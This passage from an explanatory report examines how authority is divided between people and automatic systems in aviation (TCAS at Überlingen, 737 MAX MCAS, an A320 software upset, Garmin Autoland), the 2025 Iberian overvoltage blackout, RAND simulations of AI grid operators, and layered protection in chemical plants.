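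Both crews reacted promptly, but they collided because each followed a different source of instructions. Either source would probably have kept the aircraft apart if it had been the only one. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed away from the descending Boeing. If the Boeing had carried no TCAS and stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

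The controller could not see that this was happening. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds and first showed the Boeing's descent 8 seconds before the collision. By then he had turned to another screen to guide a third aircraft. He also missed the Boeing crew's radio message that they were descending on a TCAS advisory. He was working alone at two positions while a colleague rested, a practice his managers had tolerated for years, and maintenance work had disabled the visual part of his conflict alarm.

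The Tupolev crew's manual was unclear about whether to follow TCAS or the controller. It prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS advisory, but it also described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions, and one table called the climb advisory a recommendation. The crew had trained on TCAS in a classroom and a parked aircraft, but never in a simulator. The BFU investigators believe the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

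The investigators concluded that the only workable rule is for the crew to follow the advisory at once and tell the controller afterwards. International rules now give TCAS advisories priority over the controller, according to Code7700, a website for pilots. Some newer Airbus aircraft can fly the advisory on autopilot, which removes the pilot's reaction time. Researchers have also proved mathematical properties of newer collision-avoidance logic. But neither would help if one crew still believed the controller had priority.

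### The 737 MAX and the four-second pilot

In principle, it was clear whether the pilot or the machine had priority on the 737 MAX. Boeing had given this version of the 737 larger engines, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. To make it feel like earlier models, the company added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air grew too large in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Two vanes on the fuselage measured that angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

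In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed, and MCAS took about 9 seconds to move the stabiliser that far. The limit applied to each activation separately. If the pilot countered MCAS with the trim switches, it paused for 5 seconds and could then start again, so a false reading could push the nose down repeatedly.

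On Lion Air Flight 610, which took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack vane read about 21 degrees too high. The faulty reading triggered MCAS, an automatic system that repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered these movements more than 20 times before he handed over to the first officer, who countered them less strongly. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 a faulty vane reading also triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing 157.

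Boeing had relied on the pilots to counter a false activation. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that the company assumed they would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. Drivers take less time than that, on average, to touch the controls, but the pilots had to make the right response. The committee found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than 10 seconds in a simulator. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in its 2019 final report on Lion Air 610 that the assumptions about crews followed industry guidelines but were wrong. Because of these assumptions, Boeing considered a single sensor acceptable.

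In a safety recommendation report of September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator where pilots faced the unwanted movement of the stabiliser but not the broken sensor that would cause it. In a real aircraft, the broken sensor also set off other alerts. The Lion Air crew's control column shook to warn of a stall, and messages showed that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Each alert pointed to a different problem, and none mentioned MCAS, which the pilots' manual did not explain. Like the crew of Air France 447, the pilots had to work out a cause that no display showed.

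People could still save the aircraft. The evening before the first crash, another Lion Air crew had flown the same jet with the same fault, helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. After several minutes of struggle, they switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS from a bulletin Boeing issued after the first crash, and they also switched off the motor. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser back by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

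Responsibility for the second crash remains in dispute. American and French investigators complained that the Ethiopian report gave too little attention to the crew's actions, including their use of high engine power. A better-trained crew might have survived. But if a design requires pilots to diagnose a problem correctly within seconds, amid misleading alarms, some crew will eventually fail to do so.

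### Five seconds over the Gulf

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320, was cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* says the aircraft pitched down for about 4 to 5 seconds before the autopilot corrected it. This probably happened while control was passing between the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move the surfaces that pitch and roll it. In a report quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, the airline blamed the second of these computers and noted that the autopilot had stayed on throughout.

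The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 of the 124 people on board suffered minor injuries. The 100-foot figure comes from the NTSB's preliminary findings, reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, an early discussion on a system-safety mailing list, passed on a claim that the aircraft had lost about 14,500 feet in five minutes. The crew did later descend to land at Tampa.

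AirInsight reported that Airbus told airlines intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. A fast particle can pass through a microchip and change a stored 0 into a 1. The NTSB has not confirmed this explanation. In its preliminary text, it does not mention radiation and says only that Airbus identified the design of the ELAC software as a possible contributing factor. The investigation was still open in May 2026.

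Some specialists doubt that the Sun was responsible. According to Asianet Newsable, Clive Dyer, a radiation expert at the University of Surrey, said that solar radiation that day was normal and far too weak to affect the aircraft. He suspects a cosmic ray, a particle from much further away that can flip a bit in the same way.

The origin of the particle matters less to the design of the controls than how the computer handled the bad data. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes the usual defences. Three channels can make the same calculation and vote, so that the two correct answers outvote the corrupted one. Software can also keep several copies of important values and repair any that stops matching. Daniels, who helped write such software for the landing gear of the Airbus A380, suspects that flipped bits are common at cruising height and that most aircraft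 systems keep working despite them. SIDC, the Belgian solar research centre, cites an estimate of about 60 errors an hour per gigabyte of aircraft memory at the peak of a solar storm in November 2025.

Daniels suggests, as a guess, that L104, the newest version of the ELAC software, contained a function that the other channels did not check. Airbus has published nothing that confirms or refutes this. If he is right, the fault resembles the one on the 737 MAX in one respect. The A320 has several computers for controlling pitch and the 737 MAX had two vanes, but spare equipment prevents an error only if something compares the results before the aircraft acts on them.

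On 28 November 2025, 29 days after the event, Airbus told operators of affected aircraft to return to the previous software version, L103+. European and American regulators made the change compulsory the same day. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* soon reported that fewer than 100 still needed work. Nobody on Flight 1230 could have diagnosed a software fault within five seconds, so people could correct it only for later flights. They could do that because the automatic recovery had worked and the flight recorders had survived.

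### The first emergency landing by Garmin Autoland

Garmin Autoland lands small aircraft when the pilot cannot. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start itself when it detects signs of an emergency. It picks a runway, taking account of weather, terrain and fuel, announces its plans over the radio, flies the approach, lands and brakes to a stop. A pilot can cancel it at any time by disconnecting the autopilot.

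Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, on a Beechcraft King Air flying from Aspen to an airport near Denver with two pilots and no passengers. A synthetic voice told air traffic control that the pilot was incapacitated, and the aircraft landed safely. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that both pilots had in fact remained conscious, having put on oxygen masks when the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The low pressure had triggered Autoland, as its designers intended, and the pilots chose to leave it engaged because of the icing, cloud and mountains around them.

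By the operator's account, the radio message was false. A drop in cabin pressure suggests that the pilots may have passed out, but it doesn't prove that they have. The error did no harm here because controllers cleared other traffic out of the way, which was useful whether or not the pilots were conscious. It could do harm if controllers stopped calling a crew who were able to answer, or if they expected the aircraft to follow its announced path after the pilots had taken over.

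Autoland also leaves pilots more time to intervene than the F-16 system does. The King Air's pilots delegated the landing, but they had minutes to monitor Autoland and could take back control. If they had been unconscious, they could not have intervened before the flight ended, and Autoland would have had to get everything right by itself.

### Why did some of these systems fail?

The harm an automatic action would do at the wrong moment matters more than how narrow the system's task is, since MCAS also had a narrow task and failed. A needless pull-up by Auto GCAS may spoil an F-16's attack run but usually leaves the aircraft higher and safer, whereas a needless nose-down command from MCAS just after take-off sends an airliner towards the ground. MCAS therefore needed much better evidence before acting than Auto GCAS does, yet it relied on the reading of a single vane. Auto GCAS depends on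 a position estimate and a stored map, and a serious error in either could defeat it. It limits the damage from such errors by intervening rarely and briefly.

Limits on an automatic system's authority have to cover how many times it can act as well as the size of each action. A pilot could easily have coped with one movement of the 737 MAX's stabiliser, but more than 20 in a row wore down a crew who did not know what was causing them. Pilots also need to be able to override a machine in the time available. Autoland's disconnect button is useful because the crew have minutes to press it. The 737 MAX always had switches to stop the stabiliser's movements, but pilots had to diagnose the fault before they knew to use them. At Überlingen, the crews needed a rule about whom to obey before they took off.

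We cannot estimate failure rates from these few well-known cases, because investigators study crashes far more closely than uneventful flights. The MCAS redesign is still informative, because engineers changed several of these features in the same machine. MCAS now compares both vanes, acts only once for each high reading, and can never move the stabiliser so far that the pilot cannot hold the nose up with the control column. If the vanes disagree, it switches off for the rest of the flight. US regulators let the aircraft return to service in November 2020.

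MCAS can switch off because the 737 MAX can fly without it, as Europe's aviation regulator confirmed in its own flight tests. An F-16 can also fly without Auto GCAS, so that system can switch off when a reading is doubtful. The A320's flight-control computers cannot simply switch off, because the aircraft needs its elevators until it has landed. Both kinds of system need to detect their own faults, but one that has to keep working also needs a sound replacement that can take over within seconds.

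## How do power grids react when a failure spreads in seconds?

A power grid, like an A320's flight controls, has to keep working while part of it is failing, but no single company designs a grid. Many different owners set the thousands of automatic devices that protect it, and most of these devices respond only to local measurements. On 28 April 2025, such devices disconnected power plants across Spain within seconds, and all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity before control-room operators could prevent it.

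### Frequency, voltage and reactive power

A grid stores very little electricity, so its power plants must produce as much as consumers use at every moment. Operators check the balance by watching the frequency, the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, which is 50 hertz (Hz) on European grids. INESC TEC (2025), a Portuguese research institute, explains that the frequency drops when consumption exceeds production and rises when production exceeds consumption. The heavy turbines of conventional power plants slow these changes because their momentum keeps them spinning, an effect engineers call inertia.

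Frequency is nearly the same across a connected grid, but voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through the lines, varies from place to place. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which is the size of the back-and-forth energy flow that occurs as the electric and magnetic fields around lines, motors and transformers absorb energy and return it many times a second. Reactive power is measured in megavars (Mvar). It does no useful work, but voltage rises wherever equipment supplies more of it than other equipment absorbs.

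A heavily loaded transmission line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one supplies it, which raises the voltage. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) points out that high voltages are therefore most common when lines carry little current, for example on sunny days when solar panels meet much of the demand locally. To lower the voltage, operators can connect a shunt reactor, a large coil that absorbs reactive power. Generators can also absorb it if their owners set them up that way.

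### Relays, load shedding and the control room

A protective relay measures a quantity such as current or voltage at one point and opens a circuit breaker when the reading crosses a limit. The relay and breaker can cut off a short circuit in about a tenth of a second. For milder problems, engineers may add a delay so that a brief voltage spike can pass without disconnecting anything.

Automatic load shedding protects the grid as a whole by cutting off blocks of consumers when the frequency falls too far, until the remaining plants can supply the rest. It has to finish within seconds. ENTSO-E (2023), the association of European grid operators, treats a frequency outside 47.5 to 51.5 Hz as a possible cause of a total blackout. At a fall of 1 Hz per second, the frequency drops from 50 Hz to the lower limit in 2.5 seconds. In August 2019, a disturbance of this kind in Great Britain left more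 than a million customers without power for nearly an hour, but most of the country kept its supply.

Control-room decisions take minutes. Operators rely on software to calculate what a switching action will do to the rest of the grid. This software typically runs every 5 or 10 minutes, or when an event triggers it, according to *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American research institute. EPRI notes that operators who switch equipment in quick succession can get ahead of the calculations.

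### The blackout of 28 April 2025

ENTSO-E appointed 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Engineers from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout did not affect, led the panel, and it released its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the briefing on that report, calls it the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

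In the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage on the Iberian grid swung back and forth during two periods, 12:03 to 12:08 and 12:19 to 12:22. Operators in Spain and France damped the swings by reducing Spain's exports, connecting more lines inside Spain and changing the mode of a direct-current link to France. But these measures also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage.

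At 12:32:00 the main 400-kilovolt (kV) network was still below 420 kV, the normal upper limit in most of Europe. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that large renewable plants then cut their output by about 500 megawatts (MW). Spanish rules required these plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Suppose a solar farm produces 100 MW and absorbs 20 megavars (Mvar) of reactive power. If its output drops to 50 MW, it absorbs only 10 Mvar, and the other 10 stay on the grid and raise the voltage. In the same minute, some smaller wind and solar plants also reduced their output or disconnected, and many rooftop solar panels probably switched off automatically because the voltage was too high.

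The large disconnections followed.

| Time on 28 April 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects in Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of continental Europe |
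| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco are open |

Each group of plants had been absorbing reactive power, so when it disconnected, the voltage rose for the plants still connected, and more of them disconnected. The lost production also lowered the frequency. Generators across continental Europe normally turn in step, but the Iberian ones now fell behind. Relays on the lines to France detected this and opened the lines, as designed, and the rest of Europe was hardly affected apart from a small area in the south of France.

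The direct-current link to France stayed connected longest, until 12:33:23.960 according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, which summarises the panel's earlier factual report. Until then it was still exporting power from Spain. Operators had switched it to a fixed-power mode to damp the swings, and in that mode it didn't respond to the shortage. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, defends the measure as effective and says it did not deprive Spain of any European support.

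### Why operators could not switch in the reactors

At 12:32 Spain had about 58% of its shunt-reactor capacity connected. Operators had disconnected some reactors a few minutes earlier, when the swings briefly made the voltage too low. An operator had to decide to reconnect each one and then do it by hand. They had only 79 seconds between the first rise in voltage and the loss of synchronism, and 22 seconds after the loss in Granada.

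Operators did have about ten minutes between the end of the second swing and the start of the final rise. But at the end of that time the voltage was below 420 kV, so they had no urgent reason from the readings to connect more reactors. EPRI also counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected the voltage that morning, and warns that so many can make it harder for operators to keep track of the state of the grid. However, it reports that the voltage had repeatedly climbed into the emergency range that morning, so operators had some warning that it was hard to control.

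The panel's simulations suggest that a larger reserve of equipment that absorbs reactive power could have prevented the collapse, according to Power Magazine. Even much greater inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe.

Even the official scale for grading grid incidents is designed for slower events. According to a passage from the final report reproduced in the blog post *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), the voltage in Spain was more than 10 percent too high for 16 seconds. An overvoltage counts as a violation on the scale only if it lasts more than 30 seconds.

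### Why load shedding did not help

On 28 April, load shedding in Spain and Portugal started between 12:33:19 and 12:33:22 and met its requirements. Engineers had designed it for a shortage of production, in which the frequency falls and cutting off consumers restores the balance. This time the frequency fell because high voltage was driving generators off the grid, and cutting off consumers does not lower the voltage. EPRI says it can make an overvoltage worse. With fewer consumers, the lines carry less current, and lightly loaded lines supply reactive power, which raises the voltage.

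Load shedding can also backfire on a sunny day. It disconnects whole districts, including those where rooftop panels are producing more power than the houses use. The grid then loses production it badly needs.

### How can devices that protect their own equipment bring down the grid?

High voltage can destroy insulation and electronics, and a replacement for a large transformer can take many months to arrive, so everyone benefits from relays that disconnect equipment in time. But a relay measures the voltage only at its own plant, and disconnecting equipment there changes the voltage at all the plants nearby.

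In a small invented grid, five solar farms absorb 30 Mvar each, and every 10 Mvar of lost absorption raises the voltage by 1 kV. The voltage is 432 kV, and the farms' relays disconnect them at 433, 435, 438, 440 and 440 kV.

1. A minor disturbance raises the voltage to 433 kV, and the first farm disconnects.
2. The voltage rises by 3 kV to 436, and the second farm disconnects.
3. It rises to 439 kV, and the third farm disconnects.
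4. It rises to 442 kV, and the last two disconnect together.

All five relays worked as their owners had set them, yet a 1 kV disturbance shut down every farm. If all the relays had been set to 440 kV, the same disturbance would have disconnected none of the farms, but an 8 kV disturbance would have disconnected all five at once. Higher limits make a cascade less likely to start, but not impossible. Having the farms absorb extra reactive power whenever the voltage rose would help more, because each farm would then counteract the rise.

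Spain's rules let the 400-kV network run at up to 435 kV on occasion, but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. That left a margin of 5 kV at most. The panel found that some plants had set their relays even lower than the rules allowed, and that some relays acted instantly instead of waiting for a spike to pass. In Granada, the first large disconnection came when the 400-kV network was at 417.9 kV, well below those limits, because the relay was measuring the voltage on the 220-kV side of a transformer, where it was too high.

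Owners have a reason to choose cautious settings because they pay for damage to their own equipment, while the whole country bears the cost of a blackout. Spanish rules also did not fine conventional power plants for absorbing less reactive power than they should, and several of them absorbed too little. The grid was tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, and much of that coupling came from settings that nobody had compared.

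The panel could not explain every disconnection. According to passages from the final report quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026), some plant owners had no recordings of the fault, and poorly synchronised clocks left the exact order of events uncertain. The overall pattern of rising voltage and disconnecting generators is well established, but for many individual plants it is impossible to tell whether the relay acted correctly.

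The parties disagree about who was responsible for the blackout. Red Eléctrica (2026) interprets the final report as showing that nothing it did caused the blackout, and points to incorrect disconnections and to generators that failed to control voltage as the rules required. EPRI's review, which the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, stresses the grid's chronic voltage problems and notes that fewer large generators able to control voltage were scheduled that day than on any other in 2025. The panel declined to assign liability and found no single root cause. A combination of faults spread across several owners fits the evidence better than either account.

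### What the panel recommends

Most of the panel's proposals would either make the grid respond to high voltage automatically or stop automatic devices from making it worse. The panel recommends that grid operators automate their shunt reactors, and that generators, including renewable ones, adjust how much reactive power they absorb as the voltage changes, wherever possible. UKERC says renewable plants could already do this. It adds that Red Eléctrica had asked for a rule requiring it but was still waiting for the regulator's approval when the blackout happened.

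The panel also wants Spain to keep to the European limit of 420 kV, which would leave a wider margin below the voltage at which plants disconnect. Grid operators should check generators' relay settings, and small solar systems should be able to stay connected through a short overvoltage. Operators should investigate any unexplained disconnection, even on a quiet day, since a wrongly set relay may otherwise go unnoticed until a crisis. Emergency plans should cover fast changes in voltage as well as in frequency, and load shedding should spare districts that are sending power back to the grid.

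According to the panel, the technology for all this already exists. But the panel's recommendations are voluntary, and it has no mandate to check whether anyone follows them. Automatic reactors will also need careful coordination. If several of them respond to the same high voltage at once, they may push it too low and then all disconnect again, which would repeat the problem of separate local devices.

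Similar failures have occurred outside Spain. The panel noted that a 2024 incident in south-eastern Europe had very similar root causes, and Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026 that another ENTSO-E investigation had attributed a blackout in North Macedonia to overvoltage.

### What authority does AI have over grids?

The relays and load-shedding schemes that acted on 28 April follow fixed limits set by engineers. AI is mostly used for other tasks on the grid. RAND, an American research organisation, says that grid operators already use it to predict supply and demand, monitor transmission lines and isolate faults. An AI that forecasts supply and demand doesn't decide how to respond. One that isolates faults may have more authority, because isolating a fault can mean either telling an engineer where it is or opening the switches around it. RAND doesn't specify which it means.

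Some AI systems advise operators. Q92.3's *Argonne’s GridMind* describes software from a US national laboratory in which AI agents run established grid simulations and answer questions in plain language. An operator could use it to compare options faster, but she would still have to decide and act, so it could not have helped in the 22 seconds Spain had.

AI directly controls some equipment that consumes electricity. It adjusts heating and cooling in large buildings, and it can delay a washing machine until the evening, when power is cheaper. RAND modelled a very cold week in Europe and found that AI control of buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10 percent. Each decision is minor and easy to reverse, but many buildings cutting their consumption at once could affect the grid as much as a power plant can.

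It is harder to find out how often AI opens or closes switches on the transmission network without a person's approval. RAND recommends that regulators require power companies to report every use of AI in the electricity system. Without such reports, outsiders have to rely on what the companies choose to announce.

### RAND's simulations of a grid with many AI operators

*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) simulates what might happen as more of the companies on a grid adopt AI. The model is a game with two kinds of player. Generators decide how much power to produce and try to keep their costs down. Aggregators, which buy power on behalf of consumers, decide how much to take and gain from using more. Everyone loses if production and consumption don't match. The researchers measured the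 grid's performance as the aggregators' benefits minus both the generators' costs and a penalty for any mismatch.

At each step the model picks one player at random to reconsider its decision. The player usually takes the option with the highest payoff, but not always:

probability of an option = exp(T × its payoff) / sum of exp(T × payoff) over all available options

The higher T is, the more reliably the player chooses well. If there are only two options, worth 2 and 0, a player with T = 1 picks the worse one about 12 percent of the time, and a player with T = 3 picks it about 0.25 percent of the time.

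In separate experiments, the researchers gave the AI players one of four advantages over the other players. The AI players could act more often, lost their communication links less often, had a higher T, or could consider every possible option while the others considered only small changes. The researchers tested one to twelve AI players of each kind and ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 steps.

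Only the wider choice of options caused problems. With a few AI players, performance improved slowly and then stayed high. With more, it improved faster, but more runs later dropped to a much lower level and stayed there. An AI player occasionally chose badly, and could then make a very large change that the next players often could not make up for. Players limited to small changes made small mistakes, which others could correct. Limiting the AI players to small changes as well eliminated the drop, although the grid settled at a somewhat lower level than it had reached with only a few unrestricted AI players.

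Players without AI in the model have fewer options but are not confused, although RAND's article for general readers says that they struggled to make sense of the AI operators' moves. The model treats AI as little more than a wide choice of options combined with occasional random errors. Since the researchers varied one advantage at a time, they did not test players that had the wide choice and also chose more reliably, which is what a company buying an AI system would hope to get.

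The paper has other limits, most of which Tapia and colleagues acknowledge. It is a working paper without formal peer review, and they could not fully reproduce the earlier model they built on. Their simulated grid has no relays, overloaded lines or cascading failures, so the simulations don't show how AI would behave in an emergency like the Spanish one. They are still a reason to test AI systems in large numbers, since a trial with one company would miss a problem that appears only when many companies use them.

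Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight, less critical roles for AI, or limits on what it may do. Oversight suits decisions about the next day's production, but it cannot stop a cascade that lasts 22 seconds. A limit on how far a machine can change a plant's output in one step works at any speed, whether or not the machine uses AI. The European panel proposes a similar limit for ordinary power plants, whose sudden output changes helped start the voltage rise on 28 April.

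## How do chemical plants divide decisions between operators and machines?

A chemical plant usually has a single owner, unlike a power grid, so its engineers can decide in advance which device acts first, which acts next if that one fails, and what role the operator has. They arrange these protections in layers, so that a fault leads to an accident only if every layer fails. Whether an operator counts as a layer depends largely on how much time she would have to respond.

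### From routine control to the relief valve

The basic process control system runs the plant from minute to minute, keeping temperatures, pressures, flows and levels near their targets. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), notes that engineers normally design this system for flexible operation and maximum production rather than to prevent accidents, and that accidents often result from its failure. In its technical guidance on control systems, HSE lets owners claim no better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, for ordinary control equipment.

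When a measurement leaves its normal range, an alarm alerts an operator, who can look for the cause and correct it while the plant keeps running. If she does nothing or makes a mistake, and the measurement reaches a second limit, the safety instrumented system acts automatically. It has sensors, a logic unit, and valves or switches that bring the plant to a safe state, for example by cutting off the feed to a reactor. Engineers call this a trip. They try to build the equipment so that a loss of power or signal also causes a trip. For instance, a spring may close a valve that air pressure normally holds open.

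If the pressure still rises, a relief device opens and lets some of the contents out before the vessel bursts. It is usually a valve held shut by a spring until the pressure overcomes it, so it needs no electricity or software. People can still disable it by leaving an isolation valve closed between the vessel and the relief valve. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (Bridges, 2017), a conference paper by a safety consultant, therefore lists checking this path among the steps an operator should take when an alarm sounds.

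The layers of protection have to share the time available before harm occurs. The *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) of PTQ, a refining magazine, divides the process safety time into the time before the trip and the time the shutdown function then has to work. In the hypothetical reactor that warms by 2 °C a minute, the alarm sounds at minute 2 and the point of no return comes at minute 15. If engineers set the trip at a rise of 22 °C, it acts at minute 11 and has 4 minutes to take effect. The operators' reserve cooling starts to work at minute 12, which is early enough to save the vessel but after the trip has acted. To keep the plant running, the operators have to control the temperature before minute 11.

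### What is a safety integrity level?

Engineers need to know how likely a shutdown system is to work when it is needed. The international standard IEC 61508 and its process-industry version, IEC 61511, sort such systems into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a system that has to act no more than about once a year, the level depends on its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails when it has to act.

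| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a whole safety function, from the sensor to the valve. Manufacturers sell components with a certified SIL, but the UK Health and Safety Executive expects the owner to confirm that the complete function reaches the required level. The final valve or switch is often the least reliable part.

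The chance of failure depends heavily on how often technicians test the equipment, because a shutdown valve may sit still for years without anyone noticing that it has stuck. Suppose a valve sticks once in 100 years on average and technicians test it once a year. It will stay stuck for about half a year before they find out, so it will fail about 1 time in 200 when needed. If they tested it only every ten years, the same valve would fail about 1 time in 20, which is one level worse.

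This arithmetic works for parts that wear out or jam at random, but not for mistakes in the software or specification, which are present from the first day and cause a failure whenever certain conditions arise. The standard therefore also prescribes how engineers design, check and modify a system at each level, and how many hardware faults it must tolerate.

### When does an operator's response count?

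HSE says that analysts typically assume an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action 1 time in 10. An owner who takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and regularly reviews all three, may be able to claim a failure rate of 1 in 100, but no better. In *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, HSE formally classifies an alarm and the operator's response by how much the owner claims they reduce the risk. If the claimed reduction is a factor of 10 or less, they count as a low-integrity safety function. Above that, the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the valve she closes together count as a safety instrumented system and must be designed and tested as one.

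HSE's technical guidance, which draws on an industry handbook, sets conditions for crediting an alarm as a safety measure. The alarm must be independent of the process control system, unless that system is itself a safety system. It must have the highest priority and stay visible for as long as it is active. The operator must have a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same, and the owner must verify that the operator can carry it out on top of other work.

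Bridges adds that an analyst cannot count on an operator to correct her own mistake, because whatever caused it, such as fatigue, illness or bad instructions, is probably still affecting her. The operator who responds must also be physically able to do the job, which may mean turning a stiff valve by hand, and must be out of danger by the time she finishes. In a real event she will often have no time to look up the procedure. Bridges recommends drills until the chance of failing to respond in time is below 1 in 10, which may take one drill per operator per alarm every year.

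Bridges's rule of thumb is that the operator should need at most half of the process safety time. The time allowed should also exceed 5 minutes if she can do everything from the control room, or 10 minutes if someone has to go out into the plant. In the slowly warming reactor, 13 minutes remain when the alarm sounds, so the operators may use 6.5 of them. They need 7 to diagnose the problem, decide what to do and start the cooling. Under this rule they earn no credit, even though they would have had 3 minutes to spare with no trip in place. The rule is strict because crews will sometimes be slower than usual.

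The reasons for keeping a person in this layer are in tension. Bridges values operators because they can recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown, and he prefers troubleshooting guides to fixed procedures because nobody can predict exactly what state the plant will be in. HSE, in its guidance, asks for a response that never varies. Such a response is easier to drill, and its chance of success is easier to estimate, but a machine could carry it out faster. The operator's judgement is most useful when the right action is unclear, which is also when her chance of success is hardest to estimate.

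Companies disagree about how much risk reduction to credit to alarms. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), a conference presentation, reports that some allow no credit, while others allow a factor of up to 100. ISA (2016), the professional society for automation engineers, suggests 100 as a possible maximum for a layer that includes a person. It adds that many designers are uncomfortable claiming more, even for an alarm with its own sensors and panel and a highly reliable controller. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, questions whether plants do enough to ensure even a 90 percent success rate.

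Drills could settle some of this, but they probably overstate how well operators would perform, because the operators know roughly what is coming, as the drivers in take-over experiments did. The shutdown system also depends on people, because they install, test and repair it. In *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing*, Foord blames human factors for the disappointing performance of both trips and alarms.

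### What happens to the risk when the operator has no time?

Engineers combine the layers by multiplication. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs once in ten years, the operator fails to correct it 1 time in 10, and the shutdown system fails 1 time in 200. Leaving out the relief valve, the expected number of accidents a year is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00005

or one in 20,000 years. Now suppose the process is so fast that the operator can never respond in time. She "fails" every time, so her factor becomes 1:

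0.1 × 1 × 0.005 = 0.0005

That is one accident in 2,000 years, ten times the previous rate. To restore the previous rate, the shutdown system may fail only once in every 2,000 times it is needed, so the owner now needs a SIL 3 system instead of the original SIL 2.

The improvement is expensive. If the weak point is the valve that sticks once in 100 years, technicians would have to test it about every five weeks instead of once a year, and each test may interrupt production. A second valve in the same pipe would help more, but dirt in the pipe or a careless repair could disable both. HSE also wants owners to consider making the process itself safer, not just adding a more reliable shutdown system. For example, a smaller reactor contains less material to explode, and a more dilute mixture warms more slowly, which could give the operator enough time to intervene.

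The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose half of the shutdown system's failures come from a temperature sensor that also triggers the operator's alarm. When that sensor fails, the trip doesn't act and the operator hears nothing. The accident rate is then

0.1 × (0.0025 + 0.1 × 0.0025) = 0.000275

which is more than five times the original estimate, although every component is as reliable as before. Bridges accordingly insists that the alarm and the other layers share no part whose failure could disable two of them, down to the small pipes and valves that connect an instrument to the vessel. HSE extends the principle to power supplies, cable routes and maintenance procedures. An estimate of one accident in 20,000 years is therefore mainly useful for comparing designs. Nobody can observe such a rate at a single plant, and one overlooked connection can change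 it several times over.

### Why is shutting down not always harmless?

Engineers have reason not to set every limit low and stop the plant at the slightest doubt, because each needless trip adds some danger as well as expense. The plant passes through unusual conditions as it stops and restarts, and Alhazmi (2026) notes in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* that accidents tend to cluster in those periods.

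Stopping one unit can also disturb others that depend on it. In a refinery project described in PTQ, the loss of a steam supply could have caused a cascade of safety shutdowns, much as disconnected generators did on the Spanish grid. On an offshore oil platform, operators have to stop and restart pumps and compressors in a precise order. Gerhard Koch of Siemens Energy, who sells automation for such platforms, writes in POWER that operators can lose up to a week of production through a single misstep.

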